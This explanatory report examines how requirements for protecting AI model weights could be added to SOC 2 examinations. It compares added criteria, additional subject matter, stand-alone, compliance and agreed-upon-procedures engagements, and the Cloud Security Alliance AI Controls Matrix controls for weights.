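# Adding model-weight security requirements to SOC 2 examinations

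## What a SOC 2 report covers and why model weights raise a new question

In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant gives an opinion on how a company protects the systems and information behind a service it sells. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the professional standards for the work. The company is typically a cloud provider or payroll processor whose customers hand over data and want an outside party to confirm that the data is safe. OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the most capable AI models, also have SOC 2 reports. But AI developers hold their own models as well as customer data, and policymakers and security researchers want to know how well they protect those models.

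### Weights, and why one stolen copy is enough

The developer mainly has to guard a very large file of numbers. These are the model weights, the parameters that a model learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization in the United States, singled them out in *Securing AI Model Weights* because they embody all the costly ingredients of a model: computing power, training data and improvements in algorithms. Reproducing the weights means paying for those ingredients again, whereas someone who copies them needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. A thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. According to RAND's figures from early 2024, training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for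 Google's Gemini Ultra, while producing about 750 words with a finished model cost less than half a cent.

A developer that keeps its weights to itself and sells access over the internet can refuse a request, watch for abuse and close an account. It can do none of this to a copy on a thief's own machines, and it cannot get the copy back. A company that loses a password changes the password, whereas stolen weights go on working exactly as before and the thief can pass them on. By early 2024 this had already happened to a leading model once, and on a looser reading twice, according to RAND, which called the leaks irreversible. The press reports behind that count concern a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. (Where a developer publishes its weights on purpose, there is of course no point in guarding any particular copy.)

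*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the techniques and know-how behind a model, which are held in code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads. Weights are a discrete digital object that a company can gather on secured servers. For a frontier model (one at or near the most capable level of its day), they run to terabytes, which makes unauthorized copying easier to notice. These properties help the defender and should also help an auditor, who can at least ask where the weights are and who can reach them.

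RAND accepts that developers have good reason not to publish their threat models and defenses, since sharing some of that information would be irresponsible. It also argues that a purely internal process is inadequate once a company's responsibility extends beyond its own finances, because one security team's idiosyncratic view could then have consequences far outside the company. Policymakers therefore need a way to learn how much security a developer's measures actually provide.

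A December 2026 news story shows how model-weight security is judged without an independent examination. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report on security reviews that put both companies at or just below level 3 of the five on RAND's scale of weight protection, which is enough against criminals but not against a capable state. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the story. The grade may well be right, since Faisal points out that Anthropic's own August risk report placed state attackers with novel chains of exploits outside the scope of its current safeguards. But readers who want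 to check it can rely only on assessors without internal access and a company's report on itself. An independent examiner who had access to the systems, and who gave a conclusion while keeping most of the evidence confidential, would be a clear improvement on both. SOC 2 auditors already do roughly this job for customer data.

### The parties and the report

A SOC 2 examination is an attestation, an engagement in which an independent accountant reports on whether something meets stated criteria. The company being examined is the service organization, and its customers are the user entities. The service auditor is the firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) that does the examination and signs the opinion. The company's management remains responsible for the controls, which are specific measures the company operates, such as a rule that two people must approve a sensitive action.

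Few complete SOC 2 reports are public. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) is one of them, which makes it a convenient example. METR is a nonprofit with about 30 staff that assesses whether AI models have capabilities that could lead to catastrophe. The report covers the platform it runs its evaluations on.

The longest narrative part is the system description, which management writes. It describes the infrastructure, software, people, data and procedures behind the service and defines the system's boundary. METR's boundary includes its production data stores and the interface through which staff submit evaluations, but excludes its developers' sandboxes and the internal controls of Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform and which METR relies on for the physical security of the data centers. Management also signs an assertion that the description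 is accurate and that the controls meet the criteria. The service auditor, in METR's case the Florida firm Insight Assurance, then examines the description and the controls and gives an opinion on both. The last part of the report lists the controls by criterion.

METR's report is a type 1, which covers the design of the controls on a single date, August 1, 2025. The auditor's opinion was that the controls were suitable to achieve METR's commitments if they operated effectively on that date. In a type 2 examination, the auditor also tests whether the controls operated effectively throughout a period. The report then describes the tests and their results in detail, as AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) explains. Suppose that a developer requires two approvals before anyone copies a weight file. For a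 type 1 report, the auditor would study the rule and the software that enforces it. For a type 2 report, the auditor would also check a sample of the copies made during the period for both approvals. Since a thief needs to copy the weights only once, a well-designed rule that lapses in practice offers very little protection, and a type 1 examination does not test for such lapses.

Either type of report offers "reasonable assurance," a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki says this is the same level as in a financial statement audit. The auditor obtains reasonable assurance about the controls, and the controls themselves need only provide reasonable assurance that the company will keep its commitments. Insight Assurance, writing about METR, includes the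 usual caveats that people make mistakes, people get around controls, and controls that suit today's conditions may not suit tomorrow's. A theft after a clean opinion would therefore not by itself prove that the auditor had erred.

Pawlicki also stresses that SOC 2 is not a certification. Two companies with clean reports may have had their auditors examine quite different systems and categories of control, so a reader has to read a report to know what it is worth. Some reports are worth nothing, and Pawlicki describes software vendors that allegedly promise clean opinions and draft boilerplate reports for a CPA to sign without doing an examination. According to a notice in AICPA's *System and Organization Controls*, the institute is looking into anonymous allegations about one compliance vendor.

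Not everyone may use the report. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) limits the readership to the company's management and to parties who know enough about the system to understand the findings, among them customers, prospective customers, business partners and regulators. OpenAI accordingly makes its 2025 report available to customers through an online portal, and Anthropic invites readers to request copies of its compliance documents. (A related report, SOC 3, carries an auditor's opinion without the detailed tests and results.)

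METR's report also shows why a company might want distribution restricted. It names the software METR uses to detect intruders and gives METR's deadlines for installing a critical security patch (three days) and withdrawing a departing employee's access (also three days). A similar account of the servers that hold a frontier model's weights would be useful to an attacker. For weights, restricted distribution is therefore close to what RAND was looking for, since a regulator could read the evidence without the developer having to publish it. The public would still have to rely on the regulator or on whatever summary the developer chose to release.

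### The company's own objectives as the yardstick

So the form of the examination suits the problem fairly well. The difficulty lies in what the auditor measures the controls against.

An auditor in a SOC 2 examination uses the trust services criteria, a set of 61 statements issued by an AICPA committee. They fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Some of them, the common criteria, apply whichever categories the company picks, and security, the only category in METR's report, requires no others. Seventeen of the common criteria come from a general framework for internal control and cover matters such as board oversight and risk assessment. The rest cover access to systems and premises, system operations, change management, and the risks from business disruption and outside suppliers.

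Many of the criteria contain the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives," and its meaning depends on the engagement. According to AICPA, the objectives in a SOC 2 examination relate to the company's commitments to customers and its system requirements. Commitments are declarations that management makes to customers about how a system will perform, usually in contracts, service agreements or public statements such as a privacy notice. System requirements describe how the system must function for the company to keep those commitments and follow relevant laws and industry guidelines. AICPA gives the example of criterion CC6.4, under which a company restricts physical access to data centers, backup media and similar assets to authorized personnel "to meet the entity's objectives." In a SOC 2 examination, the auditor would usually read those last words as "to meet the service organization's commitments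 and system requirements." How much physical security the criterion requires therefore depends on what the company has promised.

Suppose a developer sells access to its model and promises customers that it will encrypt their data, limit which employees can see it and delete it on schedule. The auditor tests the controls behind each promise for a year, finds that they all worked, and gives a clean opinion. During the same year, an employee with access to the research servers copies the weights and sells them. The employee touches no customer data, and the service runs without interruption. The auditor's opinion is still correct, because the developer's promises to protect customers' data did not include stopping someone from copying the model.

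A SOC 2 report can provide some information about the security of model weights. Background checks, timely patching and the removal of old accounts make every kind of theft harder, and a model that serves customers has to run on machines that may well be inside the system boundary. AICPA's definition of security includes controls against the theft of information, and the confidentiality category extends to trade secrets and intellectual property. A developer could bring its weights into the examination by choosing that category and designating them as confidential. But the confidentiality category also requires only enough protection "to meet the entity's objectives," and management sets those objectives. A developer that aims to keep out a curious employee and one that aims to keep out a foreign intelligence service could therefore both receive a clean opinion under the same criteria. The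 opinion on METR mentions no particular kind of attacker.

AICPA counts both public statements and legal requirements among the things that can shape the objectives, but this may not extend to laws and public promises about weights. The statements AICPA has in mind are those to customers, and auditors generally do not use the trust services criteria to report on compliance with a law. The accounting firm KSM also notes that AICPA's updated guidance advises companies to describe only the commitments and requirements that relate to their overall objective as a service organization, so a pledge to the public about catastrophic risk is not an obvious fit.

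The companies' documents follow the same division. Anthropic lists the SOC 2 reports for its commercial products under a commitment to the security of users' information. It discusses weight security elsewhere, in its compliance framework for SB 53 (California's frontier AI law) and other regulation. OpenAI defines the scope of its 2025 report by product, naming ChatGPT for business and its API. Either company's auditor may have tested controls that also protect weights, but someone who knows only that the report exists cannot tell.

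The obvious remedy is for the auditor to report against requirements written specifically for model weights, so that the developer no longer chooses the standard. Accountants already add criteria from outside the AICPA's list to SOC 2 examinations, an arrangement the market calls SOC 2+, and AICPA (2022) includes an illustrative report of this kind in its guide. However, the attestation standards require criteria to be relevant, free from bias, measurable, complete enough for the people who will rely on the result, and available to those people. The trust services criteria count as suitable because a body designated by the AICPA issues them, and requirements from a think tank or a government department do not automatically have that standing. Can requirements for protecting model weights serve as added criteria in a SOC 2 examination, and if so, which requirements, and who should write them?

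## Choosing how to add requirements to a SOC 2 examination

A company can add criteria to its SOC 2 examination, and the auditor then judges the same controls against a second set of requirements. It can also add what AICPA calls additional subject matter, and the auditor then examines something besides the controls, such as a figure or a published promise. AICPA's *SOC 2® + Additional Subject Matter* allows for either or both. Additional subject matter needs its own criteria, because the auditor must have a standard to judge it against. According to AICPA's *Addressing additional subject matter and criteria in SOC 2® engagement* (2019), the auditor reports on whether the company has presented the subject matter in line with those criteria. The market uses the name SOC 2+ for all of these combinations, so a developer's announcement of a "SOC 2+ for model weights" does not show what its auditor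 examined.

### Access rules, site counts and published promises

AICPA's SOC 2 guide illustrates the distinction with five examples. In two of them, the company adds only criteria, from either HIPAA, the US law on health data, or an industry group such as the Cloud Security Alliance, and the auditor still examines controls. In the other three, the auditor examines something new: a description of the company's facilities (their square footage, for instance), historical data on the availability of its computing resources, or its compliance with its own statement of privacy practices. The auditor checks the facilities description and the availability data for completeness and accuracy, and checks privacy compliance against the company's statement.

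Most requirements for protecting weights would follow the HIPAA example. For example, a rule that two people must approve any copy of the weights applies to the developer's controls, so it works as an added criterion, and the auditor would test it like any other control. The auditor would already be doing some of that work, because the trust services criteria also cover access.

A count of the sites that hold weights is additional subject matter. It is a fact about the company rather than a control, much like the square footage of a data center. If a developer states that it keeps its weights at four sites, the auditor can check the statement's accuracy by inspecting them. Checking completeness is harder, because the auditor needs evidence that there is no fifth site and would have to look for forgotten backups, copies on researchers' machines and copies at a cloud partner. The developer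 could instead adopt a rule that it keeps weights at no more than four approved sites, and the auditor could test the controls that enforce the limit. The rule seems better in most cases, since a correct count in June does not show that anything prevents a fifth site in July.

A published security commitment resembles the privacy statement. If a developer announces that everyone with access to weights will use a hardware security key and that an outside team will attack its defenses every year, the auditor could report on whether it kept both promises. Anyone can read such a commitment, which is an advantage over promises in customer contracts. But the developer wrote it, so it has the same weakness as the ordinary SOC 2 report. The promises also have to be specific, because an auditor can't test a pledge to "take security seriously."

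Whichever form the requirements take, their effect depends heavily on which systems the auditor examines. Hicks and Dettloff (2025) explain in *Upgrading and refining your SOC 2 report* that the focus is typically on the production systems that deliver a service and hold customers' information, rather than on a company's internal systems. For an AI developer, the production systems are the servers that answer customers' requests. Weights also sit on the clusters where the developer trains and tests its models, including models it has not released and may never sell. If the system description leaves those clusters out, the auditor could apply very strict weight requirements without examining the most valuable copies. A developer that adds weight requirements therefore also has to widen the system boundary to include those clusters. Whether an unreleased model is part of a service is debatable,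 and this is probably the best reason to consider an examination outside SOC 2.

### What changes in the report

Springs Hosting's *Type 2 SOC 2 with HIPAA/HITECH* (2025) is a real report with added criteria. The company's data center and hosting services are subject to HIPAA. HITECH is a 2009 law on health information technology that strengthened HIPAA. ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) is a useful comparison because it is an ordinary report of the same type on the same category, security. The title of the ANS report refers to controls relevant to security, and the Springs Hosting title adds the HIPAA/HITECH requirements.

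In the assertion, the chief executive of Springs Hosting confirms that the controls were suitably designed and operated effectively, judged against both the trust services criteria and the HIPAA/HITECH requirements. A developer's management would likewise have to sign a statement that its controls met the model-weight security requirements. Signing it would be a stronger commitment than mentioning the requirements in a blog post, even before the auditor had tested anything.

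Adding requirements also lengthens the system description. Springs Hosting's description has a separate part for the HIPAA/HITECH requirements, with entries on policies, staff training, periodic testing and incident response. A developer would have to describe where it keeps weights, who can access them and how they move between sites. Springs Hosting's description also has an entry for criteria and requirements that do not apply to its system. Readers of a report on weights should check that entry early, because a developer could use it to exclude a requirement it finds hard to meet.

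The wording of the opinion needs the most care. In the scope paragraph, Springs Hosting's auditor reports having "also examined" whether controls were suitable and effective to meet "essential elements" of the two health laws, but the opinion has no separate paragraph for those laws. The auditor concludes that, based on the trust services criteria and the health requirements together, the controls gave reasonable assurance that Springs Hosting kept its commitments to customers and met its system requirements. This hardly matters for Springs Hosting, because the company includes its HIPAA duties in the requirements its services must meet. A developer's commitments to its customers, however, may not mention theft of the model. If its auditor used the same wording, a reader could reasonably question whether the opinion covered anything beyond those commitments.

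The developer and its auditor could avoid this doubt by adding a paragraph in which the auditor concludes that the controls were suitably designed and operated effectively to meet a named set of weight requirements. They should also identify the exact version of those requirements and avoid a phrase like "essential elements," because readers can't tell who decided what was essential.

Added criteria create the most work in the table of tests. In the Springs Hosting report, the part on the trust services criteria for security runs to 115 pages, and another 95 pages cover the health requirements under headings such as administrative, physical and technical safeguards. The auditor must provide the same reasonable assurance on the added criteria as on the rest, so a quick spot check is not enough. A developer can save effort where one control meets both sets of requirements, but it should still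 expect the second set to add substantial work.

Finally, the permitted readers of the report have to understand the added requirements as well as the trust services criteria. A developer that puts everything into one report has to consider whether every customer who asks about data protection should also receive a detailed account of how it guards its weights. Issuing two separate reports would solve this problem.

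### An opinion and a mapping table

A developer can produce a similar-looking report for much less money by appending a mapping to an ordinary SOC 2 report. The mapping is a table with weight-security requirements in one column and the developer's existing controls in the other. It is management's claim that those controls correspond to the requirements. The auditor's tests of the controls against the trust services criteria do not also test them against the weight-security requirements.

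A table that maps requirements to controls can be accurate even when the developer doesn't meet a requirement. Suppose one requirement allows no more than 20 people to read the weights, and the developer maps it to a control under which managers review everyone's access each quarter. The auditor has confirmed that every review took place. Both entries concern access, but 300 engineers may be able to read the weights, with a manager approving all of them every quarter.

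A reader can usually tell within a few minutes whether the auditor gave an opinion on the weight requirements by checking the auditor's own section. If so, the requirements appear by name in the scope paragraph and in the conclusions on design and operation, and the table of tests has entries under them. Management's assertion should refer to them as well. A mapping that the auditor did not examine belongs at the back of the report, under a heading for other information. In the Springs Hosting report, that section contains management's responses to test exceptions, and the auditor states that the examination procedures did not extend to them. The same would apply to a mapping placed there.

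A SOC 2 report is harder to interpret when its system description maps the company's controls to another framework. KSM's *What's New With SOC 2* (2023) notes that AICPA's 2022 guide advises companies on how to disclose, in connection with the system description, that their controls meet another framework's requirements. The auditor examines a mapping inside the description when judging whether the description is properly presented, but this does not amount to concluding that the controls satisfied the framework for a year. If model-weight requirements appear in the description but not in the conclusions on design and operation, readers should assume that the auditor reached no such conclusion.

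A developer can draw up a mapping before the examination to find requirements that none of its controls address. But the mapping becomes a problem if the developer presents it to outsiders as if an auditor had vouched for it.

### When the requirement is a law or a contract

The AICPA's attestation standards are divided into numbered sections with the prefix AT-C, which auditors combine. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026), section 105 applies to every attestation engagement, the applicable sections of the 200 series depend on the kind of engagement, and the 300 series adds rules for particular subjects. The auditors of Springs Hosting and ANS both worked under section 105 and section 205, which governs examinations in which management makes an assertion and the auditor gives an opinion.

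An auditor can examine a company's controls and report on its compliance with laws, regulations, rules, contracts or grant agreements in the same engagement. According to paragraph .12 of AICPA's trust services criteria, the auditor performs the compliance portion under AT-C section 105 and section 315, which covers compliance with the law. The auditor cannot add a statute to the SOC 2 criteria and then report that the company complied with it.

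Effective controls don't guarantee compliance, and a developer can comply without them. For example, a law might require developers to report any theft of weights within three days. A developer with a sound reporting procedure may still miss the deadline once and break the law. Another may have no procedure but comply all year only because nobody stole anything. An auditor would favor the first developer in an opinion on controls but the second in an opinion on compliance.

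Auditors can nevertheless borrow criteria from a law without giving an opinion on compliance with it. AICPA's examples include HIPAA as a source of added criteria, and Springs Hosting's auditor reported on controls against HIPAA requirements under sections 105 and 205, with no mention of 315. AICPA's *Interpretation No. 1 of AT-C Section 315* (2022) addresses whether an auditor has to follow the compliance standard whenever the criteria come from a law, regulation, rule or contract. A developer with a legal duty to protect its weights should have its auditor determine whether that standard applies before anyone drafts the assertion.

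A SOC 2+ report with criteria from a weight-security law can show a regulator that the developer had working controls of the kind the law describes. A regulator that wants an opinion that the developer complied has to ask for one under AT-C 315. Even that opinion would not settle the legal question. PCAOB's *AT Section 601*, an older compliance standard kept by the board that oversees audits of US public companies, states that such a report is not a legal determination, though it may help lawyers and others make one.

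The rule also covers contracts. If a developer publishes a promise to keep its weights on approved servers, an auditor can treat compliance with the promise as additional subject matter, as in the privacy example. But if a government customer writes the same promise into a contract and wants an opinion on compliance with the contract, the work falls under AT-C 315.

### Engagements outside SOC 2

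Instead of adding weight requirements to a SOC 2 examination, a developer could commission a stand-alone examination under AT-C 205, which would provide the same level of assurance and also require a signed assertion. The developer would draw the boundary around its weights, wherever they are, and would not have to explain how a training cluster forms part of a service to customers. It could also send the report to a regulator without giving it to every business customer.

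Such an examination could still use the AICPA's criteria, which the AICPA permits auditors to apply to a particular type of information that an entity uses and to entities that are not service organizations. Model weights would seem to qualify. The phrase "to meet the entity's objectives" would refer to the developer's objectives for its weights rather than to its commitments to customers. Management would still set those objectives, so the examination would need outside requirements. The developer would also lose a format that customers already know, and would pay for some tests twice unless the same auditor did both examinations.

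In a direct examination, under AT-C 206, the auditor measures the subject matter without a prior assertion from management. EY's *AICPA issues new guidance* (2020) explains that the auditor still obtains reasonable assurance, but by measuring the subject matter directly rather than checking management's result. This is closer to what RAND's reviewers reportedly did when they graded OpenAI and Anthropic, but an important difference is that an auditor would have access to internal systems. The profession created direct examinations partly for companies that lack the expertise to assess a complex new subject themselves, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA's New Direct Examination Engagements Standard Uses a Practitioner's Expertise* (2020).

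That reason does not fit a frontier developer very well, because its security team presumably knows more about the company's defenses than an accountant does. According to the audit firm I.S. Partners, the standard setters advise auditors to ask a client who wants a direct examination why it does not want to provide an assertion if it has already measured itself. A developer that declined to sign anything about its own weight security would need a good answer. EY also notes that auditors cannot use AT-C 206 for work that falls under the compliance standard, so an opinion that a developer obeyed a weight-security law requires management's assertion.

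In an agreed-upon procedures engagement under AT-C 215, the auditor carries out a fixed list of steps and reports the findings from each, without giving an opinion. For weight security, the auditor might list every account that could read the weights on March 1, compare the list with the developer's approved names and report the differences. Journal of Accountancy's *More flexibility for agreed-upon procedures* (2020) says that findings must be facts that others can verify, so the auditor cannot be asked whether access was "appropriately limited." EY gives the example of a drug license with a higher royalty for sales to related parties that are not at arm's length. An auditor can recalculate the royalty as an agreed-upon procedure but cannot decide whether a sale was at arm's length, because that takes judgment the standard does not permit.

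Agreed-upon procedures suit a narrow factual question, and the auditor may issue the report for general use, which would let a developer publish it. Under the current standard, only the party that hires the auditor has to confirm that the procedures are appropriate. The intended readers no longer have to agree to them. Journal of Accountancy gives the example of a landlord who once needed the tenants' consent to the procedures and now does not. The risk is that a developer could choose procedures it knew it would pass, and every finding would still be true. A regulator could choose harder procedures if it hired the auditor itself.

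All these standards may change. The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed revisions in early 2026, but the proposed effective date is June 15, 2029, according to the Journal of Accountancy, so a developer that begins work now would use the current versions.

### Which form suits whom

Where no law or contract prescribes the form, CAQ (2022), the Center for Audit Quality, finds that the choice generally depends on the party that hires the auditor and on what the report's readers need to know. Applied to model weights, the choice looks roughly like this:

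| Who is asking | Situation | Suitable form | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | It has a SOC 2 report, and its weights sit on systems that it can bring inside the boundary | SOC 2 with added criteria (AT-C 205) | Include the training clusters, and give the weight requirements their own paragraph in the opinion |
| Developer | Its most valuable weights belong to unreleased models, or it wants to keep the details from ordinary customers | Stand-alone examination (AT-C 205) | Readers will not know the format, and some tests may be duplicated |
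| Developer | It wants to show that it kept a specific public promise | SOC 2 with additional subject matter | The developer wrote the promise |
| Customer | It wants assurance about its data and about theft of the model | SOC 2 with added criteria | Look for the weight requirements in the auditor's opinion, not only in a mapping |
| Customer | Its contract contains weight-security terms | Compliance examination (AT-C 315) | The opinion covers those terms only |
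| Regulator | It wants to know whether controls work, measured against requirements it trusts | SOC 2 with added criteria, or a stand-alone examination | Check which systems the developer left out |
| Regulator | It wants an opinion on whether the developer complied with a law | Compliance examination (AT-C 315) | The opinion does not decide the legal question, and a direct examination is not available |
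| Regulator | It wants specific facts, such as how many accounts can read the weights | Agreed-upon procedures (AT-C 215) | There is no opinion, so the regulator should choose the steps |

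## What existing SOC 2 extensions show: NIST, HITRUST and the Cloud Security Alliance

Companies already add criteria from general security frameworks to their SOC 2 examinations, which gives developers a precedent for adding their own. *Why Add Additional SOC 2 Criteria?* (2022), a client guide from the audit firm Schellman, gives three examples: NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls; the HITRUST framework, which is common in health care; and the Cloud Controls Matrix of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body. The auditor can test both sets of criteria at once, and Schellman thinks this may cost considerably less than a separate report. Schellman sells these examinations, so its estimate deserves some caution.

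None of these three frameworks was written to protect model weights, but CSA has since published a matrix for AI whose instructions to auditors mention weights many times.

### NIST SP 800-53 and the AICPA's mapping

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue that guides compliance with the law on the security of federal information systems. Schellman suggests adding it to a SOC 2 examination for companies that want to work for federal agencies or their contractors. The company can state whether the data on its system calls for low, moderate or high security, which helps readers judge the controls.

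A company can also refer to NIST without adding any criteria, because the AICPA publishes a mapping between its 61 criteria and the NIST catalogue. The mapping has 385 pairs, each linking one criterion to one control, or about six controls per criterion. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* also maps these criteria to the NIST catalogue. Three AI models separately matched NIST controls to each criterion, and Open Security Architecture listed the matches that at least two models produced. Only 135 of the AICPA's 385 pairs, or 35%, appear in this second mapping.

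The AICPA may still be right about the other 250 pairs. It lists every related control, whereas Open Security Architecture also had its raters estimate how much of each criterion a company would meet by adopting the listed controls, which suggests a narrower idea of a match. AI models may also miss the same things, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it looks. But the gap does show how much the pairing depends on judgment, because "related" can mean that two requirements are nearly the same or only that they concern the same topic. NIST's catalogue of registered mappings doesn't resolve the difference, since it had none for the trust services criteria on November 1, 2026.

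A mapping does not show that an auditor tested the NIST control, even if everyone accepts the pairing. Criterion CC6.3 covers access by role, including least privilege (giving people only the access they need) and the separation of duties. Suppose a mapping pairs it with NIST's control on dual authorization, which requires two people to approve certain actions before a system carries them out. The auditor checks that managers matched each employee's access to their role, finds no exceptions and gives a clean opinion. Nobody has checked whether any action needs two approvals, and the company may not have such a rule.

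Open Security Architecture's estimates also start from the NIST controls. They show how much of a SOC 2 criterion a company meets if it has adopted those controls. Someone reading a developer's SOC 2 report needs to know whether a developer that meets the criterion has adopted the controls. The reader can't infer this from the estimates, because a company can meet a broadly worded criterion in many ways, and only some of them involve a particular NIST control.

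To report on the dual authorization control, the auditor would have to use NIST's wording as the criterion and test each part of it. This would extend the examination, but it would protect weights only if someone applied the control to them. NIST leaves many details for each organization to fill in, including which actions need two approvals. A developer could choose payments and changes to its customer database but omit copying the weights, and the auditor could still correctly report that the control worked. Rating the system's data as high security would not solve this, because the developer would still choose the details. NIST controls could make good additional criteria for weights, but a party other than the developer should fill in the details first.

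### An opinion on HITRUST requirements and a HITRUST certificate

Springs Hosting's auditor took its health requirements from the law. HITRUST, a private organization, offers a control framework for a similar purpose. According to Schellman, an assessment against it can provide assurance that a company follows HIPAA's guidelines on sending, processing and storing health information. Schellman recommends it to companies that handle patient data for health-care organizations and may want to show customers the results of both SOC 2 and HITRUST examinations.

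When a company adds the HITRUST framework to its SOC 2 examination, the accountant judges whether the company's controls meet the HITRUST requirements and signs the opinion. HITRUST certification is a separate process in which a HITRUST-approved assessor does the work, and HITRUST reviews the result and decides whether to issue a certificate. A company therefore can't call itself HITRUST certified on the basis of a clean SOC 2 opinion. Before drafting the table of tests, the company and its accountant should also settle how much of the framework they may reprint, because HITRUST is a private organization that controls the text.

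The HITRUST requirements would add little for model weights. They are meant for health information, so they would help mainly where the weights share systems with patient data. HITRUST's certification model is more relevant. If the owner of a set of weight requirements reviewed every assessment, two auditors would be less likely to apply the same requirement differently. But the owner's staff would then see detailed evidence of how each developer guards its weights, giving attackers another place to look for it.

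### The Cloud Controls Matrix as added criteria

CSA has the most developed SOC 2 extension of the three. Cloud Security Alliance (2014) introduced guidelines for an examination called STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk) Attestation three years after SOC 2 appeared, and the AICPA collaborated on them, according to Schellman. The added criteria come from the Cloud Controls Matrix, whose version 4 has 197 control objectives in 17 domains, according to Microsoft's *Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) STAR Attestation*.

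The program has two main levels. At Level 1, a cloud provider answers a questionnaire of more than 250 questions about its own controls. Level 2 requires an independent assessment that combines the matrix with either a SOC 2 examination or a certification under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. A licensed CPA firm approved by CSA performs the SOC 2 version, according to Linford & Co's *CSA STAR Certification*. Microsoft describes the examination as based on a type 2 report, but BNN (2023), another accounting firm, notes that companies may use a type 1 report the first time.

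BNN also says that the auditor gives separate conclusions on whether the controls were suitably designed and operated effectively to meet the applicable trust services criteria and the criteria in the matrix. The separate conclusion on the matrix avoids the ambiguity in the Springs Hosting report.

Auditors can also start from an illustrative type 2 SOC 2 report that uses the Cloud Controls Matrix as additional criteria. It is included in the download for the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR Certification* (2023). An auditor of model weights could keep the report's format and replace the matrix with weight requirements. The matrix itself would be less helpful because it is a framework for cloud providers, and a weight file would presumably count as ordinary sensitive data, regardless of how much a single copy is worth.

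### STAR for AI

CSA published the AI Controls Matrix in 2025 and version 1.1 in June 2026. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that the new version has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, but describes the accompanying assessment, audit and mapping materials as more important than the number of controls. One of the domains is Model Security (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, CSA, 2026).

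The matrix is the basis of an assurance program called STAR for AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the program's options. At Level 1, a company fills in a questionnaire about its AI service and can earn a further badge if an automated system validates the answers. Neither step involves an outside auditor. At Level 2, the company extends an existing engagement to cover the AI Controls Matrix. That engagement can be for ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 (the standard for managing AI systems) or SOC 2, but only the SOC 2 route leads to an accountant's opinion.

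The Cloud Security Alliance's *Guidelines for CPAs Providing CSA STAR or STAR for AI Attestation Program* (March 2026) covers the auditor's competence and ethics, the scope and criteria of a SOC 2+ engagement, and how to submit the results to CSA's public registry. The guidelines came out three months before version 1.1 of the matrix, so a report that cites the matrix without a version number could refer to either version.

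Outsiders can check whether a frontier developer has extended its SOC 2 examination to AI by looking in the registry for a Level 2 listing by the SOC 2 route. A Level 1 listing isn't enough, because it contains only the company's own answers. A missing listing would prove little, since a developer could add criteria from another source and mention them only in a restricted report. The public descriptions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's SOC 2 reports don't show whether either report has added criteria, though a customer with access to the report can check.

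### What the AI Controls Matrix requires for weights

CSA publishes separate auditing steps for each kind of company in the AI supply chain. A frontier developer is a "model provider," a company that develops, trains and distributes models. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives a specification for each control, followed by steps for the auditor. The controls that bear most directly on weights are these:

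| Control | What the auditor looks for | Limits as protection against copying |
|---|---|---|
| MDS-08, integrity checks | The developer compares checksums of saved models at least once a year and after every transfer | Reveals changes to a model, not copies of it |
| MDS-09, signing | The developer signs its models and verifies the signature whenever a model changes hands or loads from storage | A stolen copy runs without the check |
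| LOG-03 and LOG-07, monitoring and logging | Logs record access to weights, and events such as exfiltration (unauthorized removal) trigger alerts | The developer sets the alert thresholds |
| IAM-01 and IAM-16, access | Policies restrict access to weights, require approval for sensitive model assets and limit people to what their role needs | No maximum number of people and no second approver |
| CCC-04, unauthorized changes | Only authorized people and systems can alter models, and logs record access to model files | Deals mainly with changing weights, not reading them |
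| CEK-01 and CEK-03, encryption | The developer encrypts weights in storage and model data in transit | No step to test whether weights stay encrypted while a model runs |
| UEM-11, data loss prevention | Software on workstations and GPU servers applies rules that protect model files | The policy provides exceptions for legitimate large exports |
| HRS-01 and HRS-02, staff | Engineers with access to proprietary models pass background checks, and company policy forbids leaking weights | Little effect on someone who already has access and intends to steal |
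| DCS-03 and DCS-05, transfers | Moving model files off site requires authorization, and physical media with weights travel encrypted in tamper-evident packaging | Covers transfers that people declare |
| DCS-06 and DCS-07, inventory | The developer classifies its weights by sensitivity and keeps an inventory of them | No limit on the number of copies |
| AIS-14, caches | Access controls protect the temporary copies of weights on serving systems | Covers only the temporary copies |
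| TVM-07, penetration testing | Independent testers periodically attack the developer's systems | The developer can influence the scope and the testers' resources |

A developer that met all of these requirements for a year would know where its weights were, restrict who could reach them, encrypt the stored copies and keep a record of access. An ordinary SOC 2 report does not have to show any of this. Under another control, A&A-02, the auditor also confirms that independent assessments of the developer cover its training environments, which helps to offset SOC 2's usual focus on production systems.

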